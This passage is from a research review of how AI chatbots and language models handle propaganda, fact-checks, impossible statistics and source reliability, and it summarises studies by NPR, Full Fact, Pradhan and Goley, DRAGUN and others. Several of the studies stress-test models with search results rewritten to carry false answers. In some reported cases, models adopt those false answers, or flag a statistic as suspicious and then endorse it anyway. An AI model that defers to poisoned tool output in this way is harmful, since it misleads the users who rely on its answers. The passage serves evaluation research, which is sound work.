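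The chatbots clearly rebutted the false story about three-quarters of the time. They failed to challenge it at all in 12 of 180 answers (7%), according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The search engines failed in 18 of 120 cases (15%), meaning that every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The chatbots did better even though one good link among many bad ones counted as a success for the search engines. However, all the results depend on just 15 stories.

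That leaves roughly 18% of the chatbots' answers in between. In one of these, Meta AI credited the magazine *Le Point* with a claim about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France. The magazine had published no such story, and the claim came from a video that impersonated it. Meta AI did add that it had found no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph. Like the name IBM on Saini's page, the magazine's name made the claim look more credible than its real source was.

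The AI summaries above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the ordinary links, but still rebutted most of the stories. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right. Microsoft Bing's appeared for fewer than half and failed on most of those, and DuckDuckGo's fell between the two. Perhaps the weaker summaries condense whatever the search returns, while a chatbot can search again or question the premise, but the experiment did not test this. NPR also cites a separate study, which found that about one in nine factual claims in Google's summaries were not supported by the pages the summaries cited.

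Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the failed answers still included useful context and links. Mike Caulfield, who developed the fact-checking routine described in an earlier section, told NPR that a teacher whose students did this well with a search engine would be "ecstatic". He now often starts with a chatbot when he researches a subject outside his expertise. One advantage is that a chatbot can search in several languages, which helps when a topic is a data void in English but not in another language. He has seen one find a rebuttal that existed only in Turkish.

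Chatbots sometimes took a claim's source into account. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT answered that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media rather than audited data. Poor sources may still have affected some answers. Claude cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed to rebut a story than when it succeeded, though a shortage of good pages could explain both the citations and the failures.

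### Before and after the fact-check

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, got less favourable results in a trial that began in February 2026. Its reporters questioned three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing a fact-check and again afterwards. In the first five months, they found 39 major errors. For example, ChatGPT, Grok and one of the Gemini models accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. Full Fact did not report how many questions it had asked, so the failure rate is unknown.

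Most of the errors concerned pictures and videos, which may be harder for a chatbot to trace than written claims. OpenAI pointed out that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves, and that Full Fact had used a developers' interface, not the ordinary ChatGPT. Google objected that some of the models were out of date. It also said that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google tested it. But Google ran that test after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, by which time Gemini could have found the fact-checks.

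That timing probably explains much of the difference between the two tests. NewsGuard had already investigated all 15 of the stories in NPR's experiment, while Full Fact deliberately asked its first questions before its own rebuttals were online. After the rebuttals were published, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected its answer. But two Gemini models still treated a fake photograph of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real, and Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed that he was not the mayor.

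In *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, Morgan Wack and colleagues measured this effect on a larger scale, collecting 2,268 answers from four leading models about 63 fabricated stories. The models rejected 81% of the fabrications, repeated 3%, and left it unclear whether the rest were true. They rejected 93% of the stories debunked by at least one certified fact-checking organisation, compared with 76% of the others. Exploratory results suggest that the fact-checks work partly by entering the models' training data.

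The 17-point gap may overstate the effect of a fact-check, because fact-checkers tend to choose stories that are already prominent and that other journalists are likely to have covered too. Full Fact's trial avoids this problem by comparing answers about the same claim before and after a fact-check, but it has no comparison group of unchecked claims. Together, the two results are fairly good evidence that rebuttals help.

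### Claims that nobody has rebutted

Most unsupported technical claims are less likely to be corrected than the stories in these tests. A false report about a bombed monastery contradicts what many reporters saw, and governments and journalists have reasons to correct it, but few people have a reason to check a vendor's statistic. The claim that bugs found late cost fifteen times as much to fix is unusual because someone has investigated it. A new figure on another vendor's blog would probably have no rebuttal.

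The lack of a second source is also weaker evidence against a technical claim. The hot-dog contest became implausible when no one else mentioned it, because a real one would have attracted attention. But many genuine measurements appear in only one report. If 30% of real technical results get a second independent page, compared with 5% of invented ones, then finding no other page has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 / 0.95, or about 0.74. A reader who thought the claim was 50% likely to be true should lower that estimate only to about 42%.

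The right answer to a question about such a claim is therefore often that one company makes it and no data seem to be available. NPR would reasonably have classed that answer as muddled, since its questions had known answers. Developers who trained a chatbot to do well on such tests might teach it to reject obscure claims outright.

The tests also show little about whether chatbots can tell true claims from false ones, because almost all the claims tested were false. A chatbot that denied everything would have had a perfect score in NPR's experiment. Full Fact did find one error in the other direction, when Gemini 3.1 Pro said genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated, and it gave the same answer after the fact-check was published. A fairer test for technical claims would mix planted figures with real but little-known measurements, each on a single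 page, and count how often a model accepted the wrong ones.

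## Can models tell sound technical evidence from evidence that only looks rigorous?

Language models can often spot an impossible statistic when asked to review a single claim, but they do so much less often when combining several sources into one answer. Most obscure technical claims have neither a rebuttal nor a second source, so a model has to judge them mainly by the evidence on the page.

Older models struggled even with one piece of evidence. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 school maths problems along with worked solutions. With correct solutions, the model answered 95% of the problems correctly and its average stated confidence was 0.998. When the reasoning was wrong but reached the right answer, its confidence was still 0.988. When the solutions were simply wrong, it got only 2.3% of the problems right, but its confidence was 0.93, compared with 0.74 when it had no solution to read.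 GPT-4o did better, as its confidence fell from 0.99 to 0.83 when bad reasoning reached the right answer.

### A disagreement at work

Pradhan and Goley, of Amazon, ran the most direct test of whether models can recognise false rigour. The model plays an assistant in a workplace chat where four sources disagree about a number. In one scenario, an investment firm wants to know a software company's retention rate, the percentage of customers who stay with it. A senior partner offers a gut estimate, a colleague passes on figures from a bank and from one of the company's customers, and the firm's own analyst reports a figure from a statistical model. The partner then asks the assistant for its best estimate. The other two scenarios concern the return on an advertising campaign and the share of a county's residents who have a disease.

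The analyst's figure stays the same, but the message presents it in one of six ways. In the retention scenario, these are:

1. **A bare claim.** The analyst's model gives a retention rate of 75%.
2. **A sound method without statistics.** The analyst used 18 months of data on 2,400 customer accounts and corrected for making several comparisons.
3. **A sound method with valid statistics.** The message adds a 95% confidence interval, a range that shows how uncertain an estimate is, of 72% to 78%.
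4. **A sound method with impossible statistics.** The interval is now 74.97% to 75.03%, and there is a p-value of 0.0000001, with no mention of what it tests.
5. **Misplaced jargon with a statistic.** The analyst "normalized against the cohort baseline with a heteroskedasticity adjustment" and reports a measure of fit that has no clear meaning for a single percentage.
6. **Misplaced jargon without the statistic.**

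To measure the analyst's influence, Pradhan and Goley use a Source Preference Index:

SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's figure and c is the average of the other sources' figures. Suppose the analyst's figure is 75% and the others are 45%, 48% and 45%, so c is 46%. If the model estimates 65%, the index is 19/29, or about 0.66. An index of 0 means the model's estimate equals the other sources' average, and 1 means it equals the analyst's figure.

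A high index can be reasonable, since an analyst with 2,400 accounts probably knows more than a partner with a hunch. But the index should fall when the analyst's statistics are impossible.

### Why the interval is impossible

The retention message contains everything a reader needs to find the flaw. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample, is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.0088

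or 0.88 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 73.3% to 76.7%, so it should span about 3.5 points. The message reports a span of 0.06 points, which is nearly 60 times too narrow and would take around 8 million accounts to achieve. There is an even quicker check. One account in 2,400 is 0.04 percentage points, so the whole interval is narrower than the difference that two customers would make. (The valid interval spans 6 points, which is possible because correcting for several comparisons widens an interval.)

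The flaws in the other scenarios take more knowledge to find. The advertising analyst ran an experiment in 14 regions, and there are 3,432 ways to split 14 regions into two groups of seven. A permutation test compares the real result with the result each possible split would have given. Its p-value therefore can't be lower than 1/3,432, or about 0.0003, but the p-value in the message is 0.00003. In the disease scenario, the analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between predictions and measurements, but wastewater samples and clinical records are both too noisy for such close agreement.

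Pradhan and Goley first showed the models each message on its own, told them they were statistical reviewers and asked them to point out any problems. The table shows how often the models named the specific flaw.

| Model | Retention: interval too narrow | Advertising: p-value too low | Disease: correlation too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 15% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 7% | 97% |
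| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 23% | 20% |
| Qwen3 32B | 95% | 1% | 93% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 97% | 0% | 75% |

Opus calculated the correct interval and called the reported one about 50 times too narrow. The high scores for the disease scenario are harder to interpret because the models criticized every message, including the valid ones. A model that calls most correlations suspiciously high would do well on this test even if it couldn't identify the upper limit.

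Two of the flaws are also less certain than the word "impossible" suggests. The advertising message never mentions a permutation test, and another kind of test could produce a lower p-value. For the disease scenario, Pradhan and Goley put the theoretical limit on the correlation at about 0.75, but they also cite published correlations of about 0.87, so a correlation of 0.97 is implausible rather than impossible. Only the flaw in the retention message can be proved with simple arithmetic.

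### What the models did with the flaw

When the same messages appeared in the four-source chat, impossible statistics were nearly as persuasive as valid ones. When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, Opus's index averaged 0.68 for valid statistics and 0.67 for impossible ones, while GPT-5.4's averaged 0.58 and 0.48. Across all models and scenarios, impossible statistics gave the analyst about 74% of the extra influence that valid ones did. For example, if describing a sound method produced an index of 0.50 and valid statistics raised it to 0.60, impossible statistics would raise it to about 0.57.

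Pradhan and Goley also asked the models which source they would rely on most, without requesting an estimate. The models chose the analyst 76% to 100% of the time when the message had impossible statistics, and 7% to 36% when it was a bare claim, so they weren't just anchoring on a precise number.

Pradhan and Goley argue that a rational reader should find impossible statistics no more credible than no statistics, but there is a case for finding them less credible. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 90% chance that an analyst is careful. Suppose also that careful analysts report an impossible interval 1% of the time, through a typing error, and careless or dishonest ones do so 20% of the time. An impossible interval then has a likelihood ratio of 1/20, so the odds that the analyst is careful fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 20, and the probability falls from 90% to about 31%.

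In the retention scenario, some models came close to this. Pradhan and Goley also calculated each source's share of influence. They measured how much the model's estimate moved when that source switched between a high and a low figure, and expressed this as a percentage of the total for all four sources. With a 25% share, the analyst would have average influence.

| Analyst's share of influence | Sound method, no statistics | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics |
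|---|---|---|---|
| Retention, Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Retention, Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| Retention, GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| Disease, Opus 4.5 | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Disease, Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| Disease, GPT-5.4 | 61% | 69% | 76% |

For retention, these three models gave the impossible interval almost exactly the weight of no interval at all, which meets Pradhan and Goley's own standard. The other three gave it some credit, but less than a valid interval. When choosing the most reliable source, Opus picked the analyst 94% of the time with no statistics and only 52% of the time with the impossible interval. The average of 74% therefore hides a big difference between scenarios. (The shares also include chats in which another source agreed with the analyst, so they aren't directly comparable with the index.)

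In the disease scenario, all six models gave the analyst more influence with a flawed correlation of 0.97 than with a valid one of 0.71. Five of them had usually identified the flaw when they saw the message alone, so this is the clearest case of models failing to use what they know. The advertising result was similar, but the models had mostly missed that flaw even when they saw the message alone, so not recognizing it would explain the result.

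In their written reasoning, the models sometimes pointed out a problem but endorsed the analyst anyway. In the retention scenario, the five models whose reasoning was available questioned the interval 12% to 29% of the time. Depending on the model, they still endorsed the analyst in about half to three-quarters of those cases. In one chat where the analyst said 49% and the others averaged about 82%, Sonnet wrote that the interval was suspicious and that "something seems off", then settled on 52% to 55%. In a disease chat, Opus wrote that a correlation of 0.97 might mean the analyst's model fitted its own data too closely, but later cited it as a reason to trust the analyst. In the disease and advertising scenarios, models questioned the statistic at most 6% of the time.

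### Jargon that didn't work

The analyst influenced the models little more with misplaced jargon than with a bare claim. The models did better here than the people who gave higher ratings to a paper with a meaningless equation. OLMo was a partial exception, choosing the analyst as the most credible source 78% of the time when the message contained jargon and a statistic and 9% of the time when it was a bare claim.

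The models may have been responding to how fully each message describes its data, which is a simpler cue than a mismatch between the method and the task. The sound retention message gives the source of its data and the length of the period covered, while the jargon message gives only the number of accounts. A reader who understood neither method could still sensibly prefer the first message for that reason.

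Disclosing a source's possible conflict of interest also had little effect on the models. These disclosures, such as a remark that the bank's analyst had helped to price an earlier round of investment in the company, changed the index by 0.018 on average. Replacing a bare claim with a sound method and valid statistics raised it by 0.445. But many of the disclosures were only hints, and some sounded more like recommendations, such as a remark in the disease scenario that the analyst's model had predicted an earlier surge before anyone else noticed it.

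### Inside the models

Pradhan and Goley trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the internal activity of Qwen and OLMo to see what the models represent as they read. They tested each probe on a different scenario from the one it was trained on, so that it couldn't succeed just by memorising particular words. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Probes for telling a sound method from misplaced jargon scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo, but probes for telling valid statistics from impossible ones scored 0.52 and 0.56. When reading the chat, these models therefore seem to represent what kind of analysis a message describes, but not whether its numbers are possible, at least not in a form that carries over between scenarios.

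When the models read the analyst's message alone, the second kind of probe scored 0.87 and 0.88. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the models have a signal for invalid numbers and suppress it in the chat. This goes a little beyond the evidence, because a probe that is always wrong also gets a perfect score for separating the two kinds of message. A probe trained on the disease scenario got every retention message backwards. The probes may have detected something like how precise or large a number looked, rather than a general signal that a statistic was invalid.

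The training data could explain why models learn to recognise methods but not to check numbers. Nearly all statistics in published papers are possible, so a model can predict the text well without checking them. The maths problems in post-training also provide figures that the model is meant to accept. Pradhan and Goley tested OLMo at four stages of post-training and found that the difference in influence between a sound method and jargon grew from 0.44 to 0.61, while the difference between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06.

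### Telling the models to check

Pradhan and Goley tried adding three instructions to the prompt. The first told the model to think carefully and evaluate every source critically, which had no meaningful effect. The second told it to check whether each source's statistics were consistent with one another and flag any that weren't. The third was a checklist of the exact errors in the experiment: too much precision for the sample size, a correlation above the known limit, and a method that doesn't suit the study. In practice, nobody could write this checklist without already knowing the errors, so it was meant to show the most that prompting could achieve.

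The table gives the average index before and after adding the checklist.

| Model | Impossible statistics, before | Impossible, after | Valid statistics, before | Valid, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
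| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that even the checklist produced blanket scepticism, because the models that clearly lost trust in impossible statistics also lost trust in valid ones. Sonnet's index, for example, fell by 0.30 for valid statistics. The second instruction was worse in this respect, because it lowered Sonnet's index by 0.15 for impossible statistics and by 0.17 for valid ones.

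Prompting made some models too cautious, but it also made them better at telling good evidence from bad. The checklist widened the gap in trust between the two in all six models. Opus's gap grew from 0.01 to 0.22, and GPT-5.4's grew from 0.10 to 0.28 with hardly any loss of trust in valid statistics. The second instruction, which a user could write without knowing the error in advance, lowered Opus's index by 0.24 for impossible statistics but by only 0.05 for valid ones.

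### Weighing real experimental results

A model also has to judge how much weight to give sound evidence. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* with 96,000 hypotheses from published biological data. The data cover how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes those cells need to grow, and which genetic variants are associated with which traits.

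In one case, the hypothesis is that a melanoma drug raises the activity of a gene in a line of stomach cancer cells. The model reads up to 16 results from other experiments. Some are highly relevant, such as the same drug's effect on the same gene in other cells, and some have nothing to do with the question. The model then gives the probability that an experiment it hasn't seen supports the hypothesis. The correct answer is yes for half of the hypotheses.

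Igoe and colleagues measure the weight a model gives to each new result by how much it changes the odds:

w = 10 × log₁₀(odds after / odds before)

The unit of weight is the deciban. If a result raises a model's probability from 20% to 50%, the odds rise fourfold, from 0.25 to 1, so the result's weight is about 6 decibans. The careful source in the first section's example had a weight of about 9 decibans, and the vendor's blog about 1.

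The two leading models in the test, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, are newer than those in the workplace experiment. Igoe and colleagues scored their forecasts with the Brier score, the average of (p − outcome)², where p is the forecast probability and the outcome is 1 if the experiment supports the hypothesis and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Opus 5 scored 0.277 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.288, both worse than the 0.25 a forecaster gets by always saying 50%. Their probabilities were generally too low, but they ranked hypotheses better than chance, giving a supported hypothesis a higher probability than an unsupported one about three-quarters of the time.

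There may be a good reason for this. Only about one measurement in ten is positive in the underlying data on drugs and on the genes that cancer cells need, but the researchers picked hypotheses to make the benchmark evenly balanced. If a model starts with a probability of 9% and raises it to 30% after reading the results, its odds have gone up by a factor of 4.3. The same evidence would raise a starting probability of 50% to 81%.

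Telling the models to start at 50% improved their probabilities somewhat but made them worse at ranking hypotheses. Rescaling their probabilities using known outcomes worked much better, lowering the Brier scores to 0.200 and 0.206. Most of the models' poor performance therefore came from how they scaled their probabilities rather than from misjudging which evidence was favourable.

There were also signs of trouble in how they weighed individual results. On average, supporting results raised every model's probability, contrary results lowered it, and inconclusive ones changed it little. But the changes were too large. For Qwen3 without reasoning, they were about eight times larger than the outcomes justified, and the leading models also overreacted, though less severely. (Some of this is random variation in the probabilities that models write down, which makes overreaction look worse than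 it is.)

Igoe and colleagues had bioinformatics experts rank the types of evidence by relevance. The models largely agreed with this ranking for the genes that cancer cells need, but less so in the other two areas. In the drug experiments, Opus 5 gave more weight to summaries of a drug's effects across all genes than to measurements of the gene in question. The experts' ranking could be wrong in places, and they didn't make forecasts of their own, so the benchmark can't show whether a person would have done better.

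Training helped a lot. Igoe and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3 with a reward of 1 − (p − outcome)², which is highest on average when a model states its true probability. If a hypothesis has a 70% chance of being supported, saying 70% gives an average penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying 100%. These versions had Brier scores of 0.193 and 0.207, where lower is better. A third version, trained with a different penalty that also favours true probabilities, did best, with a score of 0.177. But when the researchers trained this kind of model on only two of the areas and tested it on the third, it kept much of its improvement in calibration and almost none of its improvement in ranking hypotheses. The better calibration could also partly reflect the fact that half the hypotheses in every area were true. Learning to weigh evidence in one field therefore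 seems to do little for a model's judgement in another.

### The right words from the right speaker

A model can also judge a claim by whether it sounds right for the person making it, which requires no assessment of the evidence. In the experiment with meaningless statements described earlier, Guan tested each of the six models in two ways, answering as itself and playing a human survey participant. The models preferred the spiritual leader for New Age statements in ten of the twelve tests and had no real preference in the other two. (People had rated the physicist about 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale.)

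Switching to the vocabulary of physics lowered the spiritual leader's ratings in all twelve tests, by between 0.40 and 4.60 points, while the physicist's rose by at most 0.89. A good judge of content would have rated all the statements low, whoever the speaker was. The experiment used only two statements of each kind, so it shows that the effect exists but not how widely it applies.

The models in the workplace chat may have made a similar judgement. Pradhan and Goley acknowledge that their probe for sound methods could be detecting whether the statistical terms suit the kind of study. An analyst who describes a regional advertising experiment in the usual terms sounds right even when the p-value is impossible.

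A claimed method mattered less when the models could see how accurate a source had been. In Guan's village experiment, a forecaster with a good record of predicting river levels sometimes said he read a measuring post and sometimes said a river spirit told him. The models trusted his explanations of other natural events less if he credited the spirit, but only one of the six trusted him noticeably more when he mentioned the measuring post than when he gave no method.

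### How far the results carry over

The workplace chats are artificial in ways that could exaggerate the problem. Each scenario has four sources and one kind of flaw, and a model could take the prompt's request to help "aggregate" estimates as an instruction to combine the numbers rather than audit them. The index also depends only on the final number. A reply that adopted the analyst's figure and warned the team about the interval would be much more useful than one without the warning, but would get the same score.

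The models had no calculator and couldn't run code, but this can't explain the retention result, since they found that flaw almost every time without these tools. Developers could still have a program check every interval and p-value on a page before the model reads it. This would catch the retention error and might catch the one in the advertising message, but only if the page includes the sample size and the test the author used.

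Stronger models may also be better at checking numbers without a reminder. The best models in the workplace experiment already discounted the most obvious flaw, and newer ones probably notice more flaws. But the results for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on real experiments suggest that recent models still have difficulty weighing evidence. Nobody seems to have repeated the workplace experiment with these newer models.

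Even a model that checked every statistic perfectly would catch only careless fabrications. Saini's page gives a bare ratio, the kind of claim that had the least influence in the workplace chats. A vendor would probably persuade these models far more by inventing a survey of 2,400 projects, describing its method in the usual terms and calculating a suitable confidence interval. Checking the arithmetic would not expose the invention. A model would have to look beyond the page to find out that the survey never took place.

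## Can a model be taught to check a source as fact-checkers do?

Language models can carry out each step of a fact-checker's routine, but the systems tested so far miss most of what a careful reader wants to know about a source. Reliability labels and warnings in the prompt help a little. Teaching a model to use a source's track record looks more promising, but researchers have tried this with other AI models' answers, not with web pages.

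A developer can turn this routine, lateral reading, into a procedure for a model:

1. Write questions about the page, such as who publishes it, who pays for it and where its main figure comes from.
2. Search the web for answers.
3. Rank the results, preferring pages that are reliable and independent of the source.
4. Write a short report that cites a page for each statement.

Ranking takes the most judgement, and the earliest tool, *ReadProbe* (Zhang and Pradeep, 2023), left it to a search engine. A GPT model wrote five questions that a text left unanswered. Bing searched for each one, and the model summarised the top three results in at most 100 words, with a citation for every sentence. The prompt told the model to cite every page at least once, which discouraged it from leaving out a bad one. Early users liked the tool, but Zhang and Pradeep note that it still needed a large study with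 a control group.

*Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (Schlichtkrull, 2024) focuses on the publisher. A media background check is a short text about who owns an outlet, how it makes money, what its biases are and whether its stories have failed fact-checks. Schlichtkrull's system searched Google with seven fixed queries about each outlet and wrote the check from the results. He compared these checks with ones written by volunteers at the website Media Bias/Fact Check, which he excluded from the search. GPT-3.5 reproduced 22.7% of the volunteers' facts from memory and 26.1% with search. The scoring was noisy (a volunteer's check scored only 84.1% when compared with itself), but search clearly didn't add much.

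Even these thin checks made a model's answers more appealing. Eleven researchers compared pairs of GPT-4 answers to questions on controversial subjects or known misinformation. In 165 of 220 comparisons they preferred the answer GPT-4 had written with a background check, and in 26 they preferred the one without. On a five-point scale of how misleading the answers were, they rated those with checks 1.57 and those without 2.58. However, Schlichtkrull didn't measure whether the answers were more accurate. His participants worked on subjects such as automated fact-checking and hate speech, so they may have been unusually pleased to see a warning about a source.

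### The DRAGUN track

The most detailed test of automated lateral reading comes from TREC, a long-running series of competitions in which research teams try their search systems on the same task. Zhang, Smucker and Clarke (2026) describe the 2025 track they organised, called DRAGUN, in *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems that Help Readers*. Teams received 30 news articles from 2019 to 2021. For each article, their systems had to write ten questions a thoughtful reader should investigate and a 250-word report on what the reader should know to judge the article. The reports could cite only a fixed collection of 11 million web documents and were not supposed to give a verdict of true or false.

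Three assessors researched each article on the open web by lateral reading, looking into the publisher, the author, the main claims and the wider context. One of them merged their notes into a rubric of up to ten questions with short expected answers. Each question was worth 4 points if a reader had to know the answer, 2 if it was good to know and 1 if it was nice to know. For an article in *The Verge* about Epic Games suing Apple, one 4-point question was "What is The Verge?" The expected answers included its owner, Vox Media, and its record of no failed fact-checks in five years.

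A report's score is

S = (1/W) × Σ w × c

where w is a question's weight, c is the average credit for that question's answers, and W is the sum of the weights. An answer earns 1 if the report covers it, 0.5 if the report covers part of it, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a rubric has three questions worth 4, 2 and 1 points. A report gives one of the two answers to the 4-point question in full and half of the other, and misses everything else. Its score is 4 × 0.75 / 7, or about 0.43.

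Actual reports did much worse. Eight teams produced 28 sets of reports, and the assessors checked every report against every expected answer.

| What the report did with an expected answer | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Covered it | 5.0% |
| Covered part of it | 7.8% |
| Contradicted it | 0.8% |
| Did not mention it | 86.4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that contradictions are not a major problem for these systems, but contradictions are rare partly because the reports left so much out. When a report did address an expected answer, it contradicted the assessors about 6% of the time. The main score also treats a contradiction the same as an omission, so guessing does not lower a system's score.

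Some of the missing answers may have been impossible for the systems to find, because the assessors could use the whole web while the systems had a collection that ended around 2021. That collection probably didn't include a statement written in 2025 about *The Verge*'s last five years. But the systems could generate most of the assessors' questions between them. When Zhang and colleagues pooled the best-matching questions from all the teams, the pooled questions covered most of the rubric for most articles, and each set would still have met the limit of ten. No single system covered the rubric this well consistently.

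The organisers also built an automatic judge from an open OpenAI model, and suggest that rubrics like theirs could supply a training signal. The judge ranked the teams' reports much as the assessors did (rank correlation 0.87). It agreed with them on 86.7% of individual answers, but a judge that always chose "did not mention it" would have agreed about as often. The organisers' judge therefore seems better at comparing whole systems than at marking a single report. Neither the judge nor the assessors marked whether the cited pages supported the report.

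### Better pages, but not better reports

In *From Questions to Trust Reports*, Alwasiak, Ateia and colleagues (2026) used a small, cheap OpenAI model to write questions, and kept a varied selection. Their search worked best when the model reasoned about what information each question needed before choosing search terms. A second program then reordered the first 1,000 results. The team looked up each website in a dataset of trust scores that combines ratings from NewsGuard and others, and had the same OpenAI model judge whether each page was relevant.

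Reordering the search results made the top results more relevant and raised the average trust score of their websites, regardless of how the team had chosen the search terms. Yet the final reports averaged only about 0.08 on the DRAGUN score. Nine of the 30 reports scored zero, and the best scored 0.31.

The main reason is probably that the team measured relevance against its own questions, which matched the assessors' rubrics poorly, with an average score of about 0.14. A page gets no credit for answering a question the assessors didn't ask. A trust score also applies to a whole website, so it can rise even if the page contains nothing useful. Alwasiak and colleagues add that the evidence often addressed only part of an article's claims, and that they ran out of time to include a planned step for correcting questions.

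They submitted only one set of reports, so there is no comparison with reports written from the unsorted results. Without the better search, the reports might have been slightly worse still.

The trust scores would be a particular problem for technical claims. Any website missing from the dataset got a score of zero, and a specialist's own site, like the notes in which Bossavit traced the cost of bugs, could easily be missing. The system also didn't check whether pages were independent, so five respected sites that had copied the fifteenfold figure would have looked like five good sources.

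### Caulfield's prompt and his advice for users

Mike Caulfield, who developed the SIFT routine for students, wrote Deep Background, a prompt of about 3,000 words. It makes a chatbot plan several searches, consider how they might be biased and revise them. The user enters a claim of one or two sentences. They can then type "another round" to have the chatbot check its own work, or "source table" to list the sources it used.

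Caulfield told Panke, in *AI is less like programming and more like spreadsheets*, that he had run thousands of questions and claims through it and clicked through long lists of links by hand. With Gemini 2.5, false links began to appear at about the tenth or eleventh, so he would have recommended that model if he had checked only the first few. He later removed a section that predicted a fact-checker's verdict, because people fixated on it. When he asked whether chess lessons help children in other subjects, the answer confirmed his view that the research was against the idea, but it also mentioned promising effects on children's confidence, which he hadn't considered.

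This is much more testing than most prompts get, but the prompt's writer did it himself and reports no comparison with the same chatbot without the prompt. A model that already searches well may gain little from 3,000 words of advice.

In *SIFT for AI*, Caulfield describes a later routine for the person using the chatbot, with three steps: "get it in", "track it down" and "follow up". In one class exercise, students start with a news story that seems to say chocolate improves memory. They follow the chatbot's link to a news site and from there to the journal article, whose highlights mention flavanols (compounds found in cocoa) but do not mention chocolate. They then ask the chatbot for a table that compares the evidence for a claim with rebuttals and rates the strength of that evidence, and discuss which entries to investigate.

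The same request would suit the cost of late bugs, because it concerns the claim itself and would favour studies over copies of the claim. The routine is supported by Caulfield's experience in classrooms, where he says it was well received. He based the routine on SIFT, which has better evidence, but the SIFT trials tested whether students could judge web pages, not chatbot summaries of them.

### Labels on search results

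A search tool could rate each result so the model doesn't have to research the source. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, September 2026) included a test of this. The researchers had a model rewrite search results for 418 factual questions to include a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. On average, 14 models adopted the false information in 68.0% of their final answers, and in 56.4% even on questions they could answer correctly without searching. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, adopted it about half the time on a smaller set.

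Some of this deference is reasonable. The researchers changed only the content relevant to the answer, so a false statement could appear under a respectable web address. A model should also be less certain of its answers about facts that change over time. But models also changed more than half of their correct answers about facts that never change. All 14 answered correctly at first that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey whose 1949 flight never reached orbit.

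Yang and colleagues then added labels to the false results for six of the models and instructed them to take the labels into account.

| Label on the false results | Average share of answers that adopted them |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4% |
| Source: Reuters | 72.2% |
| Source: Wikipedia | 72.4% |
| Source: Reddit | 72.0% |
| Source: X | 71.1% |
| Reliability: 0.95 | 73.7% |
| Reliability: 0.50 | 71.8% |
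| Reliability: 0.10 | 71.5% |
| Reliability: High | 74.9% |
| Reliability: Low | 70.3% |

The source's name made almost no difference, as in Learn2Discern. The plain word "Low" worked best. Every model adopted fewer false answers with "Low" than with "High", but by only 4.6 points on average. If 0.10 means that a result is right one time in ten, models should hardly ever have adopted such a result over an answer they knew. The researchers put labels only on false results, so the experiment doesn't show whether "Low" would also make models reject true ones.

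Instructions had similarly small effects. Telling models to compare results with what they already knew lowered adoption to 67.6%, but it also lowered accuracy on correct results from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling them to verify conflicts by searching further lowered adoption to 70.0% without reducing accuracy. That instruction might work better on the real web, because each question in the experiment had one fixed false answer, which a second search would probably have found again.

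Showing a model where sources disagree may help more than rating the sources. *ConflictScore* describes a program that labels which retrieved pages support or contradict each statement in an answer, then has the model try again. This raised gpt-oss-20b's score on TruthfulQA from 82.60 to 85.03, though about half of the gain came from more careful instructions alone. The trust rating described in an earlier section added another 0.16 points, or one more right answer in about 600.

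The method can still fail when bad pages outnumber good ones. One model correctly answered that chewing gum is legal in Singapore, where only importing and selling it are banned. After the program flagged the conflict, the model switched to the wrong answer because several official-looking pages said chewing was illegal.

### Learning from a track record

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave models a record to judge sources from, rather than a rating that reports someone else's conclusion. The models answered questions with help from other AI models, called peers, after reading how those peers had answered five earlier questions. As the researchers define it, the record contains no answer key, so a model has to work out for itself which peers were right.

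In the simplest version, one of two peers was always right and the other always wrong. The researchers trained small models by rewarding right answers. To test whether the models were using the peers' records, they then swapped the peers' roles on the final question, so that the peer with the perfect record gave the wrong answer. A model that relied on the record should have failed nearly every time. But on maths questions, the accuracy of one model, Qwen 2.5 3B, fell only from 73.0% to 62.2%, which suggests it had mostly learned to judge the answers themselves.

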